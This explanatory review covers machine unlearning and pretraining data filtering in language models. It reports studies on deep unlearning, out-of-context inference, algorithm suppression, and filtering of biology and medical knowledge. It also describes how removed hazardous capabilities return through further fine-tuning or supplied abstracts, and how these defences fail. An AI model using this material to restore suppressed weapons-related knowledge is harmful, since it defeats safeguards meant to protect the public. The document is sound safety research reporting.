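A chain counts as fully disrupted if the model gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise, its score depends on how far the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact has fallen.

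On Qwen, targeting the minimum cut achieved more than four fifths of the improvement from targeting every supporting fact, with far less damage to neighbouring knowledge. On Gemma, it achieved only about a third. Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma with gradient ascent disrupted every chain, but the model then changed its answer to every question about neighbouring facts and solved none of the problems in a reasoning test. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 0.760 to 0.738, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

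Some of DUMIC's advantage comes from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's targets-only set to 236 examples, the score for the method in the table rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about half of DUMIC's improvement. DUMIC also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Its average score across the five unlearning methods tried on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, perhaps because the search found a smaller share of the chains supporting the extra targets.

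The scores also measure only what happened to the supporting facts, not whether the model could ever have worked out the target from them, or whether it still could afterwards.

### Questions that depend on the deleted fact

In other tests, researchers ask the unlearned model questions whose answers depend on the deleted fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the deleted fact is Louis Joseph's French citizenship and the question is on which continent he held citizenship. If the model answers "Europe", it may still be using the deleted fact. Deep unlearning addresses the reverse problem, in which someone infers the deleted fact from other facts, and blocking inference in one direction need not block it in the other.

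Qian and colleagues compared six logical forms of question and found that forgetting varied widely. With one unlearning method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 63.5% of its original accuracy on questions that chain two facts, but only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. With another method, it lost 5.8% on direct questions, but its accuracy on the backwards questions rose by 43.9%. Unlearning can't have taught the model the facts it was meant to remove, so some of this variation must come from changes in how the model handles backwards questions.

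Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, built a similar benchmark from public databases of facts, with paraphrased, reversed and multi-step questions. They also proposed NEDS, an unlearning method that trains the model to forget a target while keeping about ten closely related facts. They tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a score of 1 meaning complete forgetting. NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions, 0.406 on multi-step ones and 0.209 on reversed ones, while NEDS scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.725 respectively. On facts it was supposed to retain, the model scored 0.728 before unlearning and 0.698 after NEDS.

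The researchers chose retained facts with no close connection to the target, so that score is a poor measure of damage to nearby facts, even though the result looks like deep unlearning with almost no loss of other knowledge. NEDS is also designed to preserve some of those nearby facts, which may include premises that imply the target. A user could ask the model for those premises and infer the target, so a model could score perfectly on this benchmark and still fail Wu and colleagues' definition.

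Multi-step questions can also understate or overstate how much a model has forgotten. To test the fact that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, one of Dahal and colleagues' examples asks which physicist who developed relativity won it. A model can answer "Einstein" from the mention of relativity alone, without knowing anything about the prize. A wrong answer, meanwhile, may not indicate forgetting if the model could never combine the facts. Before any unlearning, Mistral-7B scored 0.582 for "forgetting" on the multi-step questions, compared with 0.253 on direct ones.

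### Whether the model makes the deduction

A model may be unable to work out a fact that follows from others it has learned. If the statements about Camila remain in the data, a user can ask about her and conclude that Xavier is Wyatt's father. When asked who Wyatt's father is, the model itself might name Xavier immediately, only after writing out who Wyatt's mother is and whom she married, or not at all. Wu and colleagues' definition treats all these cases alike.

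Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied when a model combines facts without writing out the steps. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts. It learned single facts, analogous to who someone's mother or husband is, and the answers to some two-step questions, analogous to who someone's mother's husband is. The researchers then asked it two-step questions that were not in the training data.

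The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared as the second step of some training question, even if it had learned the first fact only on its own. But if the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model almost always failed, although it could state both facts separately.

This happens because the model uses different layers for each step of a two-step question. The lower layers find the person in the middle, say Camila, and the upper layers then have to find her husband. But when the model learns "Camila's husband is Xavier" as a separate fact, the lower layers do the whole lookup, and the upper layers only turn the result into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to find Xavier from an internal representation of Camila. The researchers overcame this by passing the model's internal states through the same layers twice, so that the model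 could use those layers for both steps.

Writing out its reasoning should help the model for a similar reason. Once it has written "Wyatt's mother is Camila", her name is part of the input, and the lower layers can look up her husband just as they did in training. So a developer who tested only immediate answers might conclude that a deletion had worked, even though a user could get the father's name by asking for step-by-step reasoning.

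This was a small model with no other training, and larger models trained on ordinary text will have seen many facts used in combination. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes recall in large language models as less orderly, and says that information for later steps sometimes becomes available early and influences the answer. It also reports that this influence is greater in weaker models and on questions with more steps. A large model might therefore sometimes name Xavier without written reasoning. Its task would be harder in one respect, because each question in the small experiment specified both steps. "Who is Wyatt's father?" mentions neither Camila nor her marriage, so the model also has to find the facts that link Wyatt to Xavier.

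Removing the target alone may therefore be enough in some cases if the concern is how the model answers ordinary questions. A determined user is harder to stop, and may already know some of the facts. Someone who knows that Xavier is Camila's husband can put that in the prompt, and the model could then still say that Camila is Wyatt's mother. The two options in the table that relied on deleting the marriage from the training data would fail in that case.

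## Content inferred from scattered evidence or worked out again

To stop someone deducing who Wyatt's father is, a developer has to find a few other facts and delete them too. Sometimes there is no such short list, because thousands of documents each hold a small clue to the fact, or because the content is a method that a capable reader could invent without having seen it.

### An unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on questions about places known only by code names, such as "City 50337". Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between one of these places and another city, for instance that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. No example stated that City 50337 was Paris. The researchers then asked the model which city City 50337 was, without including any distances in the prompt or letting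 the model write out its reasoning.

GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average across five places and ten fine-tuned models. It could also use the answer to pick a common local food from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, giving the right dish a probability of 57%. Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, "out-of-context" because the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt, and "inductive" because the model has to combine many observations.

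One distance from a known city places the unknown city somewhere on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually shows which point is correct. The researchers made this harder by adding random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances and leaving out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of the unknown one. Each unknown city was still paired with about 500 known cities, far more than the three usually needed. A developer who wanted to delete the fact that City 50337 is Paris would find no example that states it, and deleting any one of the 5,045 examples about the city would have almost no effect.

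The set-up helped the model because the instructions explained that the codes stood for real cities, and all five cities were famous. In an earlier attempt with Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when the researchers gave it distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

A model so strongly biased toward famous places might output "Paris" whatever the code name. The researchers therefore used, as the baseline for open questions, how often the model produced the target answer for any of the code names. The baseline for multiple-choice questions was the model's performance before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines.

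### Coins, functions and hidden variables

The same researchers set four other tasks, with these results for GPT-3.5:

| Hidden content | What each training example showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The biases of four coins | One flip of one coin | Better than chance on which way a coin leans, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
| 19 functions, such as x + 14 | One input and its output | Wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions, but struggled with ones like 3x + 2 |
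| Which two of five functions were in use, with no names for them | Three inputs and outputs of one of the two | Above the baseline, but poor |
| Eight variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six of them was odd or even | Gave the correct values a probability of 80%, against 50% for guessing |

The coin experiment shows how much evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% reliability, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Every model preferred the answer 80%, so a user could not tell from the answers alone which coin a model was trained on. But models trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers could correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models by the strength of this preference.

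GPT-3.5's results were erratic. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never defined x + 5 correctly, giving x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate run, it did well on x + 883, which it is very unlikely to have seen often. Treutlein and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including noise, but do not settle on one.

They also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This worked worse on every task, and on the cities it was no better than the baseline. They conclude that the models probably work out the hidden content during training, not when asked about it. They did not let the models write out any reasoning, though doing so might have made the prompts more useful.

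GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks both were given, and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, gave similar results on the hidden variables. In 2024 the researchers thought it unlikely that the models of the time could reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way, because the clues would be more complex and buried among unrelated documents. Both GPT models are now old, and the improvement from one to the other suggests that newer models would do better. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it comes from only two models and their training details are secret.

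### Inferring an explanation

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested a related ability, abduction, in the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. The researchers fine-tuned the models on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots talking. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

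The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier answers matched the behavior of one of the chatbots, and asked the model its name. After one or more German answers, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time without any, so the German answers account for only part of that figure. It did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and vowel-heavy answers made it less likely to say Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

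In a second experiment, the training data also included examples of the behaviour. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model already trained on the descriptions began half its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model not trained on them took all seven to reach that level. From the third round on, the model trained on the descriptions called itself Axolotl more often than either of the other names, but this became less frequent as training continued, possibly because it was forgetting the descriptions. Imran and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe a behaviour they had been fine-tuned to show. These results are evidence that models can connect a description with examples of what it describes, though not dependably.

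### Suppressing an algorithm

Some content can be worked out again without clues. For example, someone who understands a type of problem may be able to invent an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, for solving it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this with 20 famous algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* One is Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. It repeatedly picks the unprocessed point nearest the start, then checks whether going through that point shortens the route to any of its neighbours.

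Training a model on data without the algorithm would have cost too much, so the researchers took three trained models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and suppressed one algorithm at a time. They first fine-tuned each model on roughly 3,000 questions about the algorithm, paired with answers expressing ignorance of it. To get such answers in the model's own style, they replaced the algorithm's name with a random string, recorded the model's reply and put the real name back.

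They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own outputs instead of giving it correct ones to copy. The model wrote 16 answers to a question about the algorithm. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acted as judge and gave an answer a reward $r_j$ of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

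$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four answers earn the reward, each has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the other twelve about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing, which is why the researchers had to teach it to profess ignorance first.

The researchers started each answer with a phrase claiming to remember the algorithm, so that the model could not succeed just by opening with a refusal. They also kept training it on other coding and mathematics problems to preserve its general ability.

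To check the suppression, Zhao and colleagues used about 50 questions per algorithm, and the judge read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. On average, 90% to 96% of the responses revealed nothing, depending on the model. Dijkstra's algorithm was the hardest to suppress, at 72% to 82%.

### Which algorithms came back

Each model then had to write a program that solved a problem the suppressed algorithm solves and ran about as fast as a reference version. It had 128 attempts per algorithm, each with up to 20 rounds of revision. After a failed submission, the same model acted as a checker and explained what had gone wrong. The researchers also read every program that passed and rejected those that had passed by luck.

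The researchers gave the model the problem with no hint, with a general hint, or with the steps written out in words. The general hint for Dijkstra's algorithm almost describes the whole method, since it advises picking the unvisited point that seems closest to the start and using it to update its neighbours. Even the version without a hint specifies how fast the program must be, which implies that a method of that speed exists, something the original inventors had no assurance of.

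These are some of the success rates, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers:

| Algorithm and its purpose | Before suppression, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane: the run of numbers with the largest sum | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Huffman: the most compact code for a set of symbols | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
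| Dijkstra: shortest routes from one point | 100 | 56 | 70 | 86 |
| Euclid: the greatest common divisor | 100 | 38 | 59 | 87 |
| Prim: the cheapest network joining all points | 99 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Moore: the item that fills over half of a list | 96 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt: a word within a text | 100 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| Pollard: a factor of a large number | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

Across all 20 algorithms, this model's success rate without hints fell from 81% to 30%. The rate for Gemma-4-12B, the largest of the three, fell from 80% to 35%, and the rate for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which does not reason at length before answering, fell from 38% to 7%. Without a hint, at least one model recovered each of 11 algorithms, and none recovered the other nine.

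The recovered algorithms tend to be simple. Zhao and colleagues used ratings from Luogu, a programming-contest site, as a rough guide to difficulty. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated easier and none of the six rated harder. The other two had no rating.

Moore's majority vote is the exception among the easier algorithms, though it takes only a few lines of code. The program keeps one candidate and a counter. For each item in the list, if the counter is at zero, the program makes that item the candidate. It then adds one if the item matches the candidate and subtracts one if it doesn't. An item that fills more than half the list must be the candidate at the end. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote a correct program every time it was given these steps, so what it had failed to produce was the idea of letting different items cancel out.

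Feedback made Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeed more often but did not help it recover more algorithms. Its success rate was 20.5% without a checker, 30.1% with its own feedback, and 36.6% with feedback from the much stronger DeepSeek model, but it recovered ten algorithms in all three cases. With 128 attempts, it had found at least one solution to each of those ten by the first round. Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends heavily on the direction a model takes at the beginning.

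Two attempts at Dijkstra's algorithm illustrate this. In one, the model submitted a wrong program, then one that was too slow, and in the fourth round thought of scanning the remaining points for the nearest. In the other, it kept submitting the slower Bellman–Ford algorithm. In round ten it considered handling the points in order of distance, which is the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm, but dismissed this as belonging to Prim's algorithm. By round twenty it was suggesting that the speed requirement might be a mistake.

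### Whether the algorithms had gone

The suppression may have caused that dismissal. The judge withheld the reward from answers suggesting that Prim's algorithm, or a queue ordered by distance, could solve shortest-route problems, so the model may have learned to reject the right idea without losing it.

The successes are just as hard to interpret, because the researchers suppressed the algorithm in a trained model rather than removing it from the training data. A program that looks newly derived may therefore draw on what the model retained. The researchers trained the model not to talk about the algorithm and deliberately kept the coding problems out of that training. After suppression, Gemma's success rate on the Dijkstra problem without hints rose from 52% to 88%. The extra practice on code may explain some of the rise, but a rise would be unexpected if the model had lost the algorithm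 and had to reinvent it.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can fail to produce an algorithm even when everything it learned about the algorithm is still in its weights. They left the weights unchanged and blocked the tokens that begin algorithms' names, including misspellings such as "Dijsktra". Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate on Pollard's algorithm fell from 75% to zero. Across four models, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion weights, blocking names lowered the success rate by an average of 23 percentage points. Blocking also lowered the models' scores on general coding and mathematics tests by a few points, but most of the fall in success rate probably came from losing the name as a cue for recall.

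Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after suppression as an approximate upper limit on what a model could invent, because any remaining trace of the suppressed content would help it. This holds only if suppression did not damage the model's other abilities. After they suppressed the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a method for undoing a step in text compression, Gemma's score on a mathematics contest fell from 82% to 46%, so its failure to recover the algorithm without hints is weak evidence about its ability to invent.

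A control model trained from scratch without the algorithm would settle this. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the developer would have to remove textbook pages, pseudocode, and the many programs that use the method without naming it. The developer would also train a second model of the same design on the full data, and a third after removing an equal amount of unrelated code, repeating the training of each model several times. All of these models would then attempt the same problems as the suppressed model.

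If the model trained without the algorithm succeeded as often as the suppressed one, fresh derivation would be enough to explain the recoveries. A lower rate would suggest that the suppressed model kept a trace of the algorithm, and a higher rate would mean that suppression had damaged the model. Zhao and colleagues leave this experiment to future work. For recently published algorithms, using a model whose training data ends before the publication date might take less compute.

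Even this control would leave Prim's algorithm in the data. Prim's also grows a set of points one at a time, but it picks the point with the shortest link to the set, while Dijkstra's picks the one with the shortest total route from the start. A model that learned Prim's and changed that one rule would produce Dijkstra's algorithm without any trace of it in the training data. Similarly, the retrained model in an earlier experiment completed the page about the Newland surname from pages about other families.

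### What reasoning can restore

An algorithm, unlike a phone number, can be worked out from a statement of the problem, because mathematics determines which procedures solve it and how fast they run. A model without the algorithm can search for it and test each attempt by running the program. A proof is similar, since anyone who knows the axioms and rules can check whether each step follows.

Nothing about Susan determines her phone number. Suppose that the ten digits are random and that the retain set $D_r$ contains no information about them. Let $X$ be the number and $g$ any procedure for guessing it from the retained data, however clever. Then

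$$\Pr[\,g(D_r) = X\,] \le \max_x \Pr[X = x] = 10^{-10}.$$

Better reasoning amounts to a better choice of $g$, so it cannot raise the limit, which is the same for every $g$. Making more guesses raises the chance of including the right number only in proportion to the number of guesses. A million different guesses would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it, and the model would have no way to identify the correct one.

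Much content is partly inferable and partly arbitrary. If a model knows that Susan lives in Philadelphia, it can guess the area code of her phone number, but not the other seven digits. A model that reinvents Dijkstra's algorithm cannot work out that people call it Dijkstra's. The label "City 50337" is also arbitrary, but the training examples linked it to a location. Without those examples, a model could not connect the label with Paris, however much geography it knew.

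Treutlein and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why their models could work out a function's input from its output despite the reversal curse. They suggest that simple functions, unlike a link between two invented people, follow rules the model has already learned.

So as models improve, they should recover more of the content that the remaining data determines. A better reasoner might rely on the distances and answer Ankara, or come up with the majority vote without help. It might also find a clue that everyone else had missed, such as Susan's number written out in words, but then the retained data still contained the number. If the retained data contains nothing about the number, deletion will work as well against a much stronger model as it does today. But a later model trained on the same remaining data may work out a method even if its only description was deleted.

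## Removing a whole subject from the training data

A developer who wants to remove a method from a model can delete all the training text on its subject, not just the documents that describe the method. This also removes most of the facts from which the model could derive the method, so the developer doesn't have to work out which facts imply which others. However, the model loses more ordinary knowledge, and it may still learn part of the subject from the remaining text.

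### Training without the subject

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried removing biology relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions cover related but fairly harmless material.

The filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and software searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then selected which of the rest to delete. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

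The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Much of the deleted material was not what the filter was meant to catch. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the biology filter's precision at 44% when it catches 98% of its targets, so more than half of what it flags is something else.

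O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the flagged documents. They used a little of the filtered data twice so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, against 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that presents each answer to the model separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models the researchers had trained normally and then modified to suppress the subject. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

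The researchers also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, which often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit hints in the questions. If so, a small rise on such a test doesn't prove that a model has recovered any facts.

### When the prompt supplies the information

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still read a scientific abstract, a skill they could learn from papers on other subjects. A user could supply a deleted fact about Wyatt's family in the same way.

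Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal states when the model processes text about the subject, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further on the subject and gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but less so when a task requires combining many papers, which is where a capable model would be most useful. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their models' weights private, because these companies could connect a filtered model to a restricted library for trusted users only.

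### Unwanted passages in harmless documents

A filter that keeps or deletes whole documents can't remove one subject from a document that covers several. GPT-2 was trained on English web pages but learned some French, because some of the pages quoted French phrases. Similarly, an article about indoor farming may mention salmonella in passing, and the filter can remove that mention only by deleting the information about farming too.

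In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they chose to remove medicine and keep biology, a neighbouring subject.

Rathi and Radford first needed examples of medical tokens. To find them, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal states into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They had language models describe these features and pick out the 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600. They then added neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, so that the filter would catch the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

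Labeling an entire training set this way would have cost too much, so the researchers used the labels to train a small classifier. It reads the text on both sides of a token so that it can tell a computer virus from a biological one.

The medical tokens that the classifier flags can be handled in two ways. Loss masking keeps them in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them, much like the goldfish loss. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder in the input. For the same drop in the model's performance on medicine, both methods hurt its performance on biology less than document filtering did.

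### Compute lost on the removed subject

Rathi and Radford express the damage as wasted compute. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C$ has a loss of $L$ on medical text. Let $C_0(L)$ be the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. Then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}.$$

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. This means the model trained with token removal did only as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute.

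These large slowdowns correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute, $C$, grows. If loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, an exponent chosen only for illustration, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 56% higher, and a slowdown of 30 a loss about 19% higher. The larger figure also seems to depend on extrapolation, because Rathi and Radford's smallest models would have used roughly a 900th of the compute of the largest. The smallest had 61 million weights, and they increased the training data in step with model size.

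Other tests support the main result, though. After token filtering, the largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Another model graded their answers to common health questions and judged them correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's answers. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores fell slightly in biology and did not fall noticeably in other subjects.

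The slowdown grew with model size, so Rathi and Radford describe filtering as more effective for larger models. The filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. That improvement matters to a developer who is worried about what a model can do rather than how it compares with an unfiltered model.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated how much models can improve on a removed subject by learning from the remaining data. They trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out all viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they improved about 36% as much as unfiltered models on one prediction task for viral proteins (with a wide margin of error, from 13% to 60%). On other proteins,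 they improved practically as much as the unfiltered models.

Rathi and Radford warn that their trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Even at the model sizes they tested, adding a few random labelling errors to a starting error rate of about 11% made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more ordinary text.

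### Confining a subject to weights that can be removed

Shilov and colleagues tried to make removal less dependent on good labels. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, this was one attention head out of 32 and 64 of the layer's 4,096 other processing units. Call the reserved weights $\theta_f$ and the rest $\theta_r$. For a document labelled as belonging to the subject, the software computes the usual gradients but sets those for $\theta_r$ to zero, so that one training step is

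$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta \nabla_{\theta_f} L, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r.$$

For a document that is clearly not about the subject being removed, the software switches the reserved weights off, and the rest of the model learns to work without them. Documents without a confident label can change all the weights, as in ordinary training. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights, $\theta_f$, to zero.

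Many unlabelled documents on the subject still mainly affect the reserved weights, probably because the labelled documents have already trained those weights to handle the subject, so the model relies on them whenever it comes up, and training adjusts the weights the model relied on. Shilov and colleagues checked this by turning off the masking and measuring the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Documents on the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved weights, and other documents mostly changed the rest. The other weights received updates of similar size from both kinds of document, so the contrast was weaker there.

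Experiments with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove, measured the effect of missing labels precisely. In one test, 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. The final model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model. A filter with the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the data. A smaller share leaked in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

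A second experiment used Wikipedia, whose software labels each article by topic. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights and removed biology in three ways. A weak filter deleted biology articles, a strict filter also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science, and the masking method reserved weights for biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance.

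The biology articles still take part in training, so masking is not exact unlearning. Unlabelled documents train both sets of weights together, so what the reserved weights have learned can influence the other weights. Removing the reserved weights also leaves anything the model could work out from other knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could bring the subject back through the prompt, as with filtering.

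### How much text brings the subject back

Someone who has a model's weights can train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this on up to 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, and report that the filtered models substantially resisted relearning it. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the facts rather than failing to express them.

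305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single training run of that length costs about $50 if someone already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text may be the harder part, since building the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that far less text was enough to undo the filtering. They deleted the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the training set's tokens. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, then needed only 100,000 tokens from medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. When they filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, it needed 230,000. When they combined document filtering with occasional training steps that made medical text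 less probable, it needed 2.09 million.

The two experiments measured different things, which probably explains part of the gap between 100,000 tokens and 305 million. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, but it has to learn the facts to do better on a test of them.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, argue that a model needs less data to learn a missing subject because of what it has learned from other text. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on data with 97% of the text about the programming language Rust removed. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they put the Rust documents back, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.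 It had presumably learned much of what it needed from other programming languages.

Marosi and Antal used chess to test whether such savings are specific to the subject or whether trained models learn everything faster. They removed training on how to respond to check (an attack on the king), and later trained some models on the real responses and others on a scrambled version. Models trained from scratch needed about the same amount of data to learn either version. Models already trained on the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled version as the real one.

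Researchers disagree about how model size affects recovery of a removed subject. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for proteins, but they trained models of every size on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

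*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written for governments, concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and adds niche scientific topics to the cases where filtering does not last. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts complex fields such as science and engineering with simpler tendencies such as toxicity. These reviews draw on some of the same experiments, so they do not independently confirm each other. Stephen Casper, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, was also in the writing group for the Safety Report.

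Biology is also both broader than toxicity and a different kind of content, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. O'Brien and colleagues mainly emphasize the second. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small part of its data. To write an insult, a model needs only ordinary words and some idea of what people find hurtful, which it can pick up from novels, news reports, or a few examples in the prompt.

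The breadth of a deletion should still matter, because a broad one removes much of the material a model would use to rebuild the content. Deleting the whole genealogy site would remove the pages that let a model complete the Newland page, and deleting every textbook on network algorithms would remove Prim's algorithm along with Dijkstra's.

The two filters in the Wikipedia experiment give a rough idea of how much neighbouring subjects contribute to a model's knowledge of biology. After the weak filter, the model needed 85 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model. After the strict filter, which also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science, it needed 92 million. The weakly filtered model had evidently learned some biology from those subjects, but deleting them only slightly increased the training needed to restore that knowledge.

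Marosi and Antal tested the explanation more directly. They trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurs. When these models first encountered a check, their highest-ranked legal reply matched the move played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all kinds of games. The filtered models had therefore learned almost everything about choosing between replies from games without checks.

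Their training had not taught the models that a chess player must respond to a check. In a related experiment, a model's training games included checks, but the model was never trained to predict the move right after one. It gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model.

Marosi and Antal then widened the deletion to related positions, in which the king is not in check but a careless move would expose it. They estimate that this reduced the remaining data's contribution to the skill by 63%. Removing random positions instead reduced it by 19% or 33%, roughly the share of positions removed. The related positions therefore supply much of what a model needs to rebuild the skill. But more than a third of the contribution remained, and some of that must come from the way pieces move, which a model can learn from every game of chess.

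*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter. In chess, much of a deleted skill did emerge from the remaining data. But chess follows a few fixed rules that every game illustrates, while biology includes many facts that someone had to discover by experiment. A model cannot work out such a fact if no remaining document reports it or gives evidence for it, just as it cannot work out a person's phone number that is missing from the data.

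## Unlearning without retraining: leftover traces or reconstruction

Most approximate unlearning methods train the finished model a little further, which takes less compute than retraining it from scratch. They often stop the model from giving the unwanted answer, but establishing whether they erase the information behind it is much harder.

### Running training backwards

Gradient ascent uses the ordinary training step with the sign reversed. If $L_f$ is the loss on the forget set, each step is

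$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \nabla_w L_f$$

and makes the forgotten text less probable. Training once lowered the loss on these examples, so raising it again should roughly reverse the effect.

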